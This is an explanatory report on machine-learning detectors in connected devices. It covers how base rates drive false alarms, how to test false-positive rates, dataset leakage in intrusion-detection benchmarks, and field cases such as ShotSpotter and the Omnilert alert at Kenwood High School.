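# Machine-learning detectors in connected devices: precision, reliability and supply-chain transparency

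## What are learned detectors in connected devices, and what would it mean to verify one?

A learned detector is a machine-learning model that classifies whether an input shows a particular event, based on patterns in its training data. It might detect an attack in network traffic, an intruder in a camera image, a gunshot in audio or a worn bearing in sensor readings. Manufacturers increasingly build these models into connected devices, which are physical products with a processor and a network link, such as cameras, routers and industrial sensors. These devices make up the Internet of Things (IoT).

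Verifying a detector means showing, by proof or by test, that it meets a stated requirement. Someone therefore has to write down the requirement and examine the same model that ships in the product, under conditions like those the product will work in. A buyer of a cheap device that has passed through several companies can't assume that anyone has done any of this.

### Small devices and smaller models

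Many connected devices are constrained devices, with little memory, computing power or energy. The usual vocabulary is maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards. Its *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) defines a constrained node as one that lacks characteristics people otherwise take for granted in Internet-connected machines, often because of cost, size, weight or energy. Bormann concedes that this definition is not rigorous and adds rough size classes. The classes for microcontrollers, single chips that usually combine a processor with its memory, run from well under 10 kilobytes of working memory to about 1,000. Home routers fall in a class with 16 to 128 megabytes, and Bormann does not really count them as constrained. The IETF's steering group approved the text for publication in July 2026 (IESG,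 *Document Action*, 2026).

Microcontrollers are slow and use little power. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, gives a common clock speed of 20 to 200 megahertz and power consumption of milliwatts or even microwatts, which lets a device run for months or years. The cheapest chips have far less memory than the rest. The one used in *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) has 16 kilobytes of flash storage, 512 bytes of RAM and no circuit for multiplication. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of microcontrollers in use at about 250 billion and cites a forecast of 11 billion installed devices with machine learning on such chips in 2027, up from about 2 billion in 2022.

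A model uses both flash and RAM. Flash keeps its contents without power and stores the program and the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned), while RAM holds intermediate results during a calculation. A model that needs more RAM than the device has may fail without any error message, according to *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025). The applications in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) needed between 76 and 254 kilobytes of RAM. The ESP8266 chip has 160 kilobytes in total, and *Empowering IoT Security* (Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the chips common in smart plugs and bulbs.

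The models are small. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf Tiny benchmark suite, describes typical neural networks of this kind as smaller than 100 kilobytes. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four traffic detectors for industrial networks that took up 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes each. A detector of radio jamming in *CITADEL* (2026) has 1,362 parameters and occupies about 6 kilobytes of flash.

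### What the detectors look for, and where they run

Network intrusion detection is the oldest of the main uses. Traditional systems compare traffic with stored descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, so they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. A learned detector works from examples instead. Some models learn from traffic that people have labelled as attack or harmless. Others learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, so they also raise alarms about unusual but harmless traffic.

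Because so much traffic is now encrypted, these detectors rarely read its content. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift to flow records instead. A flow record summarizes one exchange between two machines, giving their addresses, the port numbers (which indicate the service in use), the protocol and statistics about the packets. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) lists typical inputs, including byte and packet counts, the time between packets and the number of different destinations. Other designs use raw traffic, as in *RepTC* (Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues, 2026), whose model takes the first few hundred bytes of each two-way session.

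Camera detectors often check for one thing. In an MLCommons benchmark task modelled on smart doorbells, a network classifies a 96-by-96-pixel image as "person" or "no person". Sound detectors listen for a wake word such as "Alexa", and the same approach can be used to detect gunshots or a baby's cry. Examples of machine faults are scarce because well-kept machines seldom break, so engineers often train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, only on recordings of normal operation. When it reproduces a new recording badly, the system flags a possible fault.

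Any of these models can run on the device, on a gateway (a router or similar box through which several devices reach the network) or in the cloud. *Leveraging Machine Learning Techniques in Intrusion Detection Systems for Internet of Things* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off for intrusion detection. A central system is easier to manage and update, but sending it the data uses bandwidth and takes time. Detectors spread over many devices respond faster but are harder to keep synchronized. Raghuwanshi and colleagues also consider energy, weighing what the device uses for computing against what its radio uses.

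A detector's location also determines what traffic it can examine. Ieropoulos and colleagues put theirs on an ESP32, a common Wi-Fi microcontroller, where it could examine only traffic to and from that chip. If they had switched the radio to capture everything nearby, the chip would have lost its stable network connection. A gateway handles the traffic of a whole household or workshop. In Chehade and colleagues' system, the gateway either runs the classifier itself or passes the work to a microcontroller, which uses 0.50 to 1.41 millijoules per session. Across all their hardware, a decision took between 0.63 and 18.59 milliseconds. The system in *Think Fast* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2025) keeps a small detector on the gateway and sends a snapshot of the gateway's condition, under 1.2 kilobytes, to a large language model in the cloud, which helps interpret the alarm.

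### From dataset to device

Ieropoulos and colleagues' project shows the steps clearly because they carried out most of them themselves. They connected an ESP32 with a temperature and humidity sensor to a test network and recorded its traffic for 24 hours while a script launched attacks at random times. They used the attack times to label each row of the resulting 5.1-megabyte dataset as legitimate or anomalous. They deleted addresses, port numbers and timestamps, partly to keep the model from relying on details specific to one network. They then trained a small neural network on a computer, converted it to C code and loaded it onto the chip, where it took up 26 kilobytes.

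In a commercial product, the dataset and the trained model usually come from different parties. University groups publish many of the datasets. Edge-IIoTset, on which Hakim and colleagues trained their models, comes from a laboratory testbed with fourteen categories of attack. The device maker, a software supplier or the chip vendor trains the model, normally on larger machines, and the device only runs it. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as the dominant one for microcontrollers.

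The next stage is conversion, which covers all the steps that turn the trained model into the file or code that runs on the device. Engineers typically use free tools from large technology and chip companies, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite or STMicroelectronics' STM32Cube.AI. For the jamming detector, *CITADEL* describes merging some layers of the network into others and then quantising it, which means storing its numbers as 8-bit integers, with 400 sample inputs used to set the scale. The model files for two different runtimes, the programs that execute a model on the chip, were 6,008 and 6,832 bytes. Both files need checking before anyone can assume that they always give the same answers as the original model. In its benchmark, MLCommons sets the accuracy target for the doorbell task at 80% to allow for the effects of quantisation and rounding.

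The manufacturer then combines the model with the operating system and drivers into firmware, the software that ships inside the device. For many consumer products, a contract manufacturer does this and another company sells the device under its own brand. Updates depend on both companies and on the hardware. Bormann's classes of upgradability range from devices that accept patches while running to devices that the owner can only discard. BSI's *Consumer IoT*, a page from the German federal cybersecurity office, explains that Europe's baseline security standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, covers products from smart watches to washing machines and that manufacturers can apply it voluntarily. Under the standard's provisions, listed in jtsec's *table requirements and provisions ETSI EN 303 645*, the manufacturer must publish how long it will support the product. A constrained device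 that cannot receive updates should allow its owner to isolate it from the network and replace the hardware.

A learned detector may need an update even when its code has no bug. Data in the field rarely match the training data, as Pavan and colleagues point out, and they can keep changing for as long as the device is in use.

Suppose a home router runs a five-kilobyte traffic classifier, about the size of the smallest model that Hakim and colleagues built. For each flow, the classifier receives sixteen numbers that encode the protocol, the broad range of each port number and a few connection flags, and it returns "attack" or "harmless". The chip vendor trained it on a public dataset and includes the converted model in its software kit, the drivers and libraries that customers use to build firmware. A contract manufacturer uses that kit to build the router and its firmware. A retail brand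 sells the router and runs the phone app that shows the alarms. The brand has the vendor's leaflet, which gives one accuracy figure, but it doesn't have the training data or the original model, and it has never tested the classifier in a customer's home.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) could help the brand. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product and how they depend on each other. A company that learns of a flaw in a library can use its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that library. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, datasets and how they were made.

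### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose the vendor tested the router's classifier on 10,000 flows, of which 1,000 were attacks, with these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,040 | 8,960 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags (950 of 1,000, or 95%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags (90 of 9,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (950 of 1,040, or about 91%). The base rate is the share of all inputs that are real events (1,000 of 10,000, or 10%).

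Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table. Precision combines both rows, so it also depends on the base rate and falls when attacks become rarer. This is why El Mahdaouy and colleagues warn that even a detector with a low false-positive rate can overwhelm analysts with alerts.

Researchers often merge precision and recall into one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

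The router's F1 is about 93%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is higher at 98.6%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still reach 90% accuracy on the same flows. That detector's recall would be zero, and so would its F1. F1 has a bias too, since it penalises a missed attack and a false alarm equally, while few router owners would consider them equally bad.

Benchmarks differ in which of these numbers they limit. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf Tiny sets accuracy targets for recognising images, people and keywords. For machine faults, it uses AUC, the probability that the model scores a random abnormal sample above a random normal one. Only the streaming wake-word task limits errors directly, to eight false positives and eight false negatives in a twenty-minute recording with fifty wake words. A system at that limit has 84% precision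 and recall, and raises 24 false alarms an hour, which would be too many for a burglar alarm.

### Three different requirements

A buyer who asks whether a detector works may be asking about its precision, reliability or security. Precision here means few false alarms in ordinary use. Reliability means the detector keeps behaving as it did in the test, in other homes and factories and in later years. Security means it withstands a deliberate opponent, who may disguise an attack as harmless traffic or have tampered with the model before the device left the factory.

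Success on one of these does little to predict success on the others. Hakim and colleagues tested four models on traffic from a network not used in training, and separately used a search algorithm to alter test inputs so that the models would misjudge them. All four did poorly on the new network, though a recurrent neural network did best and a decision tree worst. The order reversed under the deliberate alterations, which cut the recurrent network's accuracy to 6% but left the decision tree with roughly half of its original accuracy. The second experiment was a single run on 100 inputs per model. Its algorithm also changed the input numbers directly, whereas a real attacker has to send packets that still work.

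Chehade and colleagues tested a more realistic attack by inserting extra bytes at packet boundaries. Their classifiers, which had scored between 96% and almost 100% on clean data, lost accuracy on all three datasets, and random bytes generally lowered it more than zeros did.

The requirements also call for different tests. Testing precision requires a large amount of harmless traffic in realistic proportion to attacks. Testing reliability requires repeated measurements over time from several networks. A fixed test set is weak evidence of security, because an opponent can study the detector and choose inputs that the test set doesn't contain. Speed and memory also need testing. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* cautions that a model with a good offline score may still be unsuitable for a gateway if nobody has measured how it handles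 a burst of traffic.

For the hypothetical router, a precision requirement might allow one false alarm a month in an average home. A reliability requirement might be that 95 out of 100 homes stay within that limit for the whole support period, and a security requirement might be that padding an attack's packets with extra bytes does not hide the attack. The retail brand could write these requirements into its contract with the manufacturer. To check compliance, it would have to test the converted file in the router's flash memory with traffic from real homes. The vendor's leaflet doesn't include the file or the traffic.

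## Why can an accurate detector raise mostly false alarms?

In the router vendor's hypothetical test, 91% of the alarms were correct, but one flow in ten was an attack. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary home traffic. If they make up one flow in 10,000, fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be correct, even though the classifier's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged.

### From recall to precision

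Recall is the probability of an alarm given an attack, and precision is the probability of an attack given an alarm. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Attacks that raise an alarm make up a share b × r of all flows, and harmless flows that raise one make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

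precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A million flows at the lower base rate contain 100 attacks, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless flows, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

Better recall would hardly help, because the false alarms would remain. A classifier that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 1%. To make half the alarms correct with recall at 95%, the vendor would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its present value. The table gives the precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 95%.

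| False-positive rate | 1 attack in 10 flows | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 49% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Public datasets tend to fall near the left-hand column or beyond it. Hoummady and Jaafar (2026), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection*, trained tree-based models and neural networks on an IoT dataset dominated by a few kinds of attack, mostly floods of traffic. The best models of both types exceeded 99% accuracy. The neural networks recognised legitimate traffic better than the tree-based models did, but still only 96% of it, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4%. With one attack per 10,000 flows, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct, even if the model caught every attack.

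A low false-positive rate per decision can also produce many false alarms across a fleet. Suppose a brand has sold 100,000 devices that each judge 1,000 time windows a day, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each owner gets a false alarm about every 100 days and may be content with that, but the brand's support desk gets 1,000 a day. If ten devices are attacked that day, for one window each, about 1% of the alarms are correct.

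### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

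Axelsson's computer example is a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which writes a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are correct. With a recall of 70%, which he considers more realistic, 58% are correct. He then groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%.

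Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to show whether that officer would still be reading the alarms. In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

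Axelsson compared his target of one false alarm per 100,000 events with the few published test results then available. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than the target. The best of those that looked for known attacks came close to it, but he doubted that the result would carry over to real networks. The testers had varied the attacks between training and test but, as far as he could tell, had kept the harmless background traffic much the same, so the tests included little new harmless traffic that could trigger false alarms.

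The argument's weak point is its base rate, which Axelsson says he assumed and did not measure. But the conclusion would still hold if the true rate were ten times higher. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, the tolerable false-positive rate would rise to one in 10,000, still a hundredth of the hypothetical router's 1%.

He also left open what should count as one decision, which matters when comparing products. A false-positive rate of 0.01% per packet means 100 false alarms an hour on a network that carries a million harmless packets an hour. The same rate per ten-minute window means about one false alarm in ten weeks. Buyers can't work out how often a detector will raise false alarms from a leaflet that gives the percentage without the unit.

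### Showing that false alarms are rare

Suppose the vendor improves the router's classifier and wants to show that its false-positive rate is now below 0.0095%. The simplest test is to run harmless flows through it and check that none raises an alarm. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent flows is (1 − f)ⁿ. The vendor needs enough flows to push this chance below 5% for any rate above the limit. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 / f flows, with f set to the limit. For 0.0095%, that is about 32,000 flows.

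The vendor's original test had 9,000 harmless flows. Even if none had raised a false alarm, the test could only have supported an upper limit of about 0.033% on the false-alarm rate. At that rate, precision in the home could be as low as 22%. For a home with 1,000 flows a day, the requirement of one false alarm a month means a rate of 0.0033%, and a test would need about 90,000 harmless flows to support that limit.

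The test is also hard to pass. A classifier whose true rate of false alarms is exactly at the limit has only a one in twenty chance of processing 32,000 flows without a false alarm, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails about a quarter of the time. The vendor can allow for a few false alarms by planning a longer test. Allowing one requires about 50,000 flows, and allowing two requires about 66,000.

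All these figures assume independent samples, but samples of network traffic are not independent. A smart thermostat that contacts the same server every minute produces thousands of nearly identical flows, and a classifier that gets one of them right will probably get the rest right. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering with the design effect, which equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ for m samples per cluster with a correlation of ρ between them. Suppose the 32,000 flows come from 32 homes, 1,000 from each, with a modest correlation of 0.1. The design effect is about 101, so the flows provide only as much information as roughly 317 independent ones. The vendor could then support a limit of only about 0.95%, which is a hundred times too high.

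Recording in more homes would therefore help much more than recording for longer in the same homes. The homes also have to resemble the customers' homes, because a false-positive rate measured on one network may not hold on another, as Hakim and colleagues' results on an unfamiliar industrial network suggest.

### Alarms in the field

Public audits of deployed detectors are scarce, and the most detailed ones concern microphones and cameras rather than routers. ShotSpotter is a network of acoustic sensors that detects gunfire in cities. Software classifies each suspicious sound, and then a company employee examines the recording, normally in under a minute, and decides whether to alert the police. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) states that officers responded to 940 of these alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as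 shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded (5%) and could not settle the other 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

An unconfirmed alert may still be real gunfire. Police counted a shooting as confirmed if they had evidence such as a weapon, ballistic traces, video, a witness, a victim or a 911 call. Someone who fires into the air and leaves may produce none of this evidence. Precision was 13% if all 771 unsettled alerts were false and 95% if all of them were real gunfire. The police department argued that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it did not record such changes. ShotSpotter replied that the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported.

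The city's contract set a performance target of 90%, which the company usually met outside Manhattan. The score was the number of alerts sent, divided by the alerts sent plus the shootings that the system had missed or wrongly dismissed. This resembles recall, except that it counts false alerts as successes, so more false alarms raise the score. In January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 20 shootings, for a score of 84%. Another hundred false alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 91% and met the target.

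More recent purchases have not come with better data. On December 2, 2026, Phoenix's city council voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years to keep using FireFLY, a competing system that uses machine learning to classify gunshot-like sounds. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the police cited an internal evaluation in which response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. That figure is useful, but it does not measure how many of the alarms were correct.

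The camera case comes from Baltimore County, Maryland, where the public schools use Omnilert software to look for guns in surveillance footage. On October 20, 2025, it flagged a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer anyway, and at 7:23 the first patrol officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. Police drew their guns on the student. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag alone.

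The inspector general also looked at how often the system's alerts mattered. In *What is Omnilalert?*, Matthews (2026) reports that the vendor's monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required such a call.

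Four students who sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026 say more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figures do not quite support that, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Flagging a replica can count as a correct detection under the software's criteria even when no police are needed.

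The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that the student had a gun. Such a score also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model has learned from equal numbers of images with and without guns, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. In that mixture, an image that scores 90% is nine times as likely to contain a gun as not. But if one image in a million at a school contains a gun, the probability that an image with that score contains one is about nine in a million. Developers can correct for this only if they have a decent estimate of the real base rate.

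### Stricter thresholds and second opinions

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes some correct ones, and precision improves only if the false-positive rate falls faster than recall. How much recall the router would lose depends on how far the scores of attacks and harmless flows overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, and the present threshold gives 95% recall and 1% false positives, then raising the threshold until precision reaches 50% would reduce recall to about 54%. The owner would get far fewer false alarms, but the router would miss nearly half of the attacks. If a few odd but harmless flows had very high scores, recall at the same precision would be lower still. On a small chip, a suitable threshold may not exist, since an 8-bit score has only 256 possible values.

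Checking each alarm a second time looks more promising. Suppose the router sends every flagged flow to a second classifier with the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate, and the two classifiers make mistakes independently. Together they catch about 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless flows, which raises precision from 0.9% to about 47%.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. The only harmless flows that reach the second classifier are those the first has wrongly flagged, so its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is the wrong figure to use. If it wrongly confirms 30% of the first classifier's false alarms, precision is about 3%. This can easily happen when both models are trained on the same dataset with the same inputs. For example, both may classify a software update as an attack because it contacts dozens of unfamiliar servers. A second stage is more useful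 when it has different evidence, such as the device's own log or a second camera angle.

Human reviewers who get the same recording as the software share part of this problem. ShotSpotter's staff dismiss most of what the sensors pick up, yet police confirmed only 13% of the remaining alerts in June 2023. Reviewers or software also wrongly dismissed between two and eleven real shootings each month in Manhattan in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller.

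At Kenwood High School, the vendor's reviewers forwarded the alert. The school system's own staff correctly rejected it within two minutes, but this did not stop the police response. The principal had opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, and did not notice the cancellation until after speaking to the police. The inspector general found that the way the system displayed alerts could cause people to overlook a cancellation. A confirmation stage therefore needs to be tested as part of the whole chain, including what happens on the phones of people who receive the first alarm.

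### Waiting for several alarms

Another approach is to wait for more than one warning. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. In a simple version for the router, the app notifies the owner only if the classifier flags at least three of ten consecutive flows. If the classifier misjudges 1% of flows and its errors are independent, a group of ten harmless flows triggers a notice about 0.011% of the time, while a group made up entirely of attack flows almost always triggers one. If one group in 10,000 is such an attack, precision is about 47%, about the same as with the independent second classifier.

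Correlation also weakens this remedy. If a nightly backup resembles data theft, the detector will flag all ten flows every night. An attack that needs only one or two flows will never reach the count of three, and an attacker who knows the rule can spread out a longer attack to stay below that count.

Grouping alarms, so that fifty warnings about one camera become one entry, saves the reader time but does not necessarily improve precision. The router's 95 correct alarms could all come from a single attack and merge into one entry, while the 9,999 false alarms might come from hundreds of unrelated causes and leave hundreds of entries.

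### What a miss costs

Low precision can still be acceptable if checking an alarm takes little effort and missing an event does serious harm. Responding to alarms is worthwhile on average when precision × the loss avoided is greater than (1 − precision) × the loss from responding to a false alarm. At the router's precision of 0.9%, the loss avoided by stopping an attack has to be more than about 105 times the loss from responding to a false alarm. That may well be true if the response is an automatic second scan, but it is less likely if the response is to cut off a household's heating controls or send someone out to look.

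In New York in June 2023, police spent 426.9 hours on alerts that they did not confirm, counting one officer per response, or roughly three and a half hours for each of the 122 confirmed shootings. Nobody had called 911 in 33 of those shootings. If only those count as the system's contribution, the figure rises to about 13 hours each. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is too much. Chicago's voters overwhelmingly supported a return to gunshot detection in a November 2026 referendum, as CBS News reported in *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*.

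Counting officer hours leaves out the harm to the people the police stop, who had no say in the threshold. Missing a gun can be far worse than a false alarm. In a lawsuit against Omnilert, a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's pistol, though Matthews notes that no court has established this. A lower threshold might catch more guns in such cases, but it would also send schools more alerts like the one at Kenwood.

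The calculation also assumes that the owner keeps responding to alarms. With 1,000 flows a day, the hypothetical router sends its owner about ten false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every ten days. An owner who turns off notifications after a week then gets no benefit from the 95% recall.

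## Do test results hold on a network the detector has not seen?

The precision figures for the hypothetical router assume that its classifier keeps its 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate in every home. The vendor measured both on a public dataset from an outside laboratory. Researchers usually find that a detector performs much worse when they move it from such a dataset to another network. It is harder to determine how much of the drop is due to the model, because many of the datasets contain errors and some of the tests are flawed.

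### How researchers make the datasets

Recordings of real networks contain private data, and nobody can reliably label every attack in them. Most researchers therefore launch attacks on a small test network and use the attack times to label the traffic, as Ieropoulos and colleagues did with their temperature sensor. In *FIRCE*, Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with ten commercial smart-home and entertainment devices. They recorded each device for eight hours, during which one laptop launched every type of attack three times.

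A model trained on such data can pick up shortcuts, which are features (such as the packet sizes of one attack tool) that predict the label in the training data but have no lasting connection with the attack. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) found a likely case in CIC-IDS2018, a popular dataset of simulated attacks. Models were surprisingly good at recognising cross-site scripting, an attack that hides code in the content of web pages, even though flow records leave that content out. Campos suspects the models had learned the timing or length of the flows that the simulation happened to produce.

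The labels can also be wrong. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list labelling errors in CIC-IDS2018 and its predecessor, CIC-IDS2017, and note that both datasets separate attacks from harmless traffic in time more neatly than a real network would. In the first release of a water-monitoring dataset, *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), the labels were set by a threshold rule on eight of the model's input columns. A decision tree given only those columns recovered the label 99.5% of the time by learning the rule, so its score does not show that it can detect attacks.

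### Why random splits inflate the scores

Developers test a model on records kept out of training, often chosen at random. But attack flows are often as alike as those of the smart thermostat, and an attacker guessing passwords can produce thousands of them within minutes. Suppose a developer randomly puts 70% of the flows in the training set and the rest in the test set. If a test flow has ten near-copies, the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The model can then score well by recognising flows that are almost identical to those it was trained on.

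The effect was large in the water data, where sensors took a reading every second or two, so neighbouring rows are almost identical. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.976 with a random split. Another, trained on earlier rows and tested on later ones, scored 0.341, though *AquaSense-ICS* bases this lower figure on a single run.

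Developers can reduce the leak of information between training and test data in several ways. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) uses CICIoT2023, a dataset with 33 types of attack, and trains on the earlier part of each recording and tests on the later part. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) puts each recording file entirely in either the training set or the test set. A review of industrial data, *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), warns that splitting by time isn't enough. Information still leaks if a time window spans the boundary between training and test data, if developers scale the inputs using the whole dataset, or if they tune the alarm threshold on the test data.

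Leaving a whole attack type out of the training data can lower detection more than splitting the data by time. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. A random forest detected practically every attack with a random split, and 99.5% when trained on the earliest 70% of each attack type and tested on the rest. When a whole attack type was missing from the training data, it detected an average of 70% of the attacks of that type. The average was 37% for XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, and 18% for a small convolutional network.

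### Bad data or bad models?

Campos held out whole campaigns, where a campaign is one run of an attack with all the flows it produced. Campos trained the model on all campaigns except one, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each campaign, so flows from the same run couldn't appear in both the training and test data.

On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest trained to separate attacks from harmless traffic scored an F1 of 0.997 with a random 70/30 split. When whole campaigns were held out, the best forest scored 0.519 and caught 38% of attacks. The best model overall, XGBoost, scored 0.596 and caught 47%.

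Campos then repeated the held-out test on a corrected dataset, for which other researchers had rebuilt the flows from the original recordings and fixed the labels. XGBoost now scored 0.949 and the forest 0.905. The model types and the recorded network had not changed, so bad data must explain much of the earlier failure. A model trained on wrong labels learns false patterns, and some of its correct answers are marked as mistakes when the test labels are wrong too.

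The two results are not fully comparable, however. Campos used default settings for the random split but limited the depth of the trees and removed some of the harmless training traffic for the held-out campaigns, so the training method may account for part of the drop. Some held-out campaigns also used a tool that was absent from the training data. For example, all the denial-of-service attacks took place on one day with five different tools. On the other hand, Campos kept only the successful attacks from the corrected dataset, which may have made detection easier.

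Even the model that scored 0.949 would raise mostly false alarms on a network where attacks are rare. Its precision and recall, given the share of attacks in the corrected dataset, imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 3% of the model's alarms would be correct.

Campos also trained models on the original 2017 dataset and tested them on the 2018 one, which has similar attacks on a different network. The random forest scored 0.776, about the same as the best random forest trained on the 2018 dataset and tested on campaigns held out from it (0.767). XGBoost scored only 0.381, because it missed three quarters of the attacks. When the datasets were swapped, no model scored above 0.46. A new network is therefore not always harder than a new campaign on the old one, and a result for one model and one pair of networks is weak evidence of how other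 models will perform or how results will carry over between other networks.

The detectors passed the stricter test on one dataset, UNSW-NB15. A random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on attacks and on harmless traffic) of 99.3% with campaigns held out. A commercial traffic generator produced the dataset's attack traffic, so a new campaign may look much like the old ones.

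All of these datasets imitate office networks of ordinary computers and servers. They offer some guidance on how to test a detector, but little evidence of how well one would work on a network of cameras, sensors and controllers.

### Small detectors on two other industrial networks

Hakim and colleagues trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset: a decision tree, a feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. These models are closer to what a cheap connected device could run. The researchers then tested the models, without retraining, on Gotham, which has traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

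The three datasets have few features in common, so the researchers reduced each record to the sixteen numbers that the hypothetical router uses. Each of the two ports falls into one of four categories: none, well-known, registered or dynamic. The protocol also falls into one of four categories, and each of four connection flags is either on or off. That allows only 4 × 4 × 4 × 2⁴ = 1,024 different inputs.

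The home test set had 59,893 records, so almost all of them must repeat inputs from the training data. A lookup table with 1,024 entries could have classified them. This helps explain why all four models had an F1 of about 0.97 on the home test set, and why the tree and the feed-forward network gave different results on only five records.

F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, with its natural mix of traffic, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT. Chance variation in training doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers retrained every model five times and tested it on Gotham again, the scores stayed low, although those of the convolutional network varied a lot.

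Hakim and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from each input, to find out what the tree and the feed-forward network relied on. In both, the five most important inputs were all port categories, which made up 83% of the total importance in the tree and 73% in the network. The tree's top input was whether a record had no destination port. In Edge-IIoTset, 40.5% of the attack traffic had no destination port, but such records were 96 times rarer in Gotham's attack traffic and 435 times rarer in WUSTL-IIoT's.

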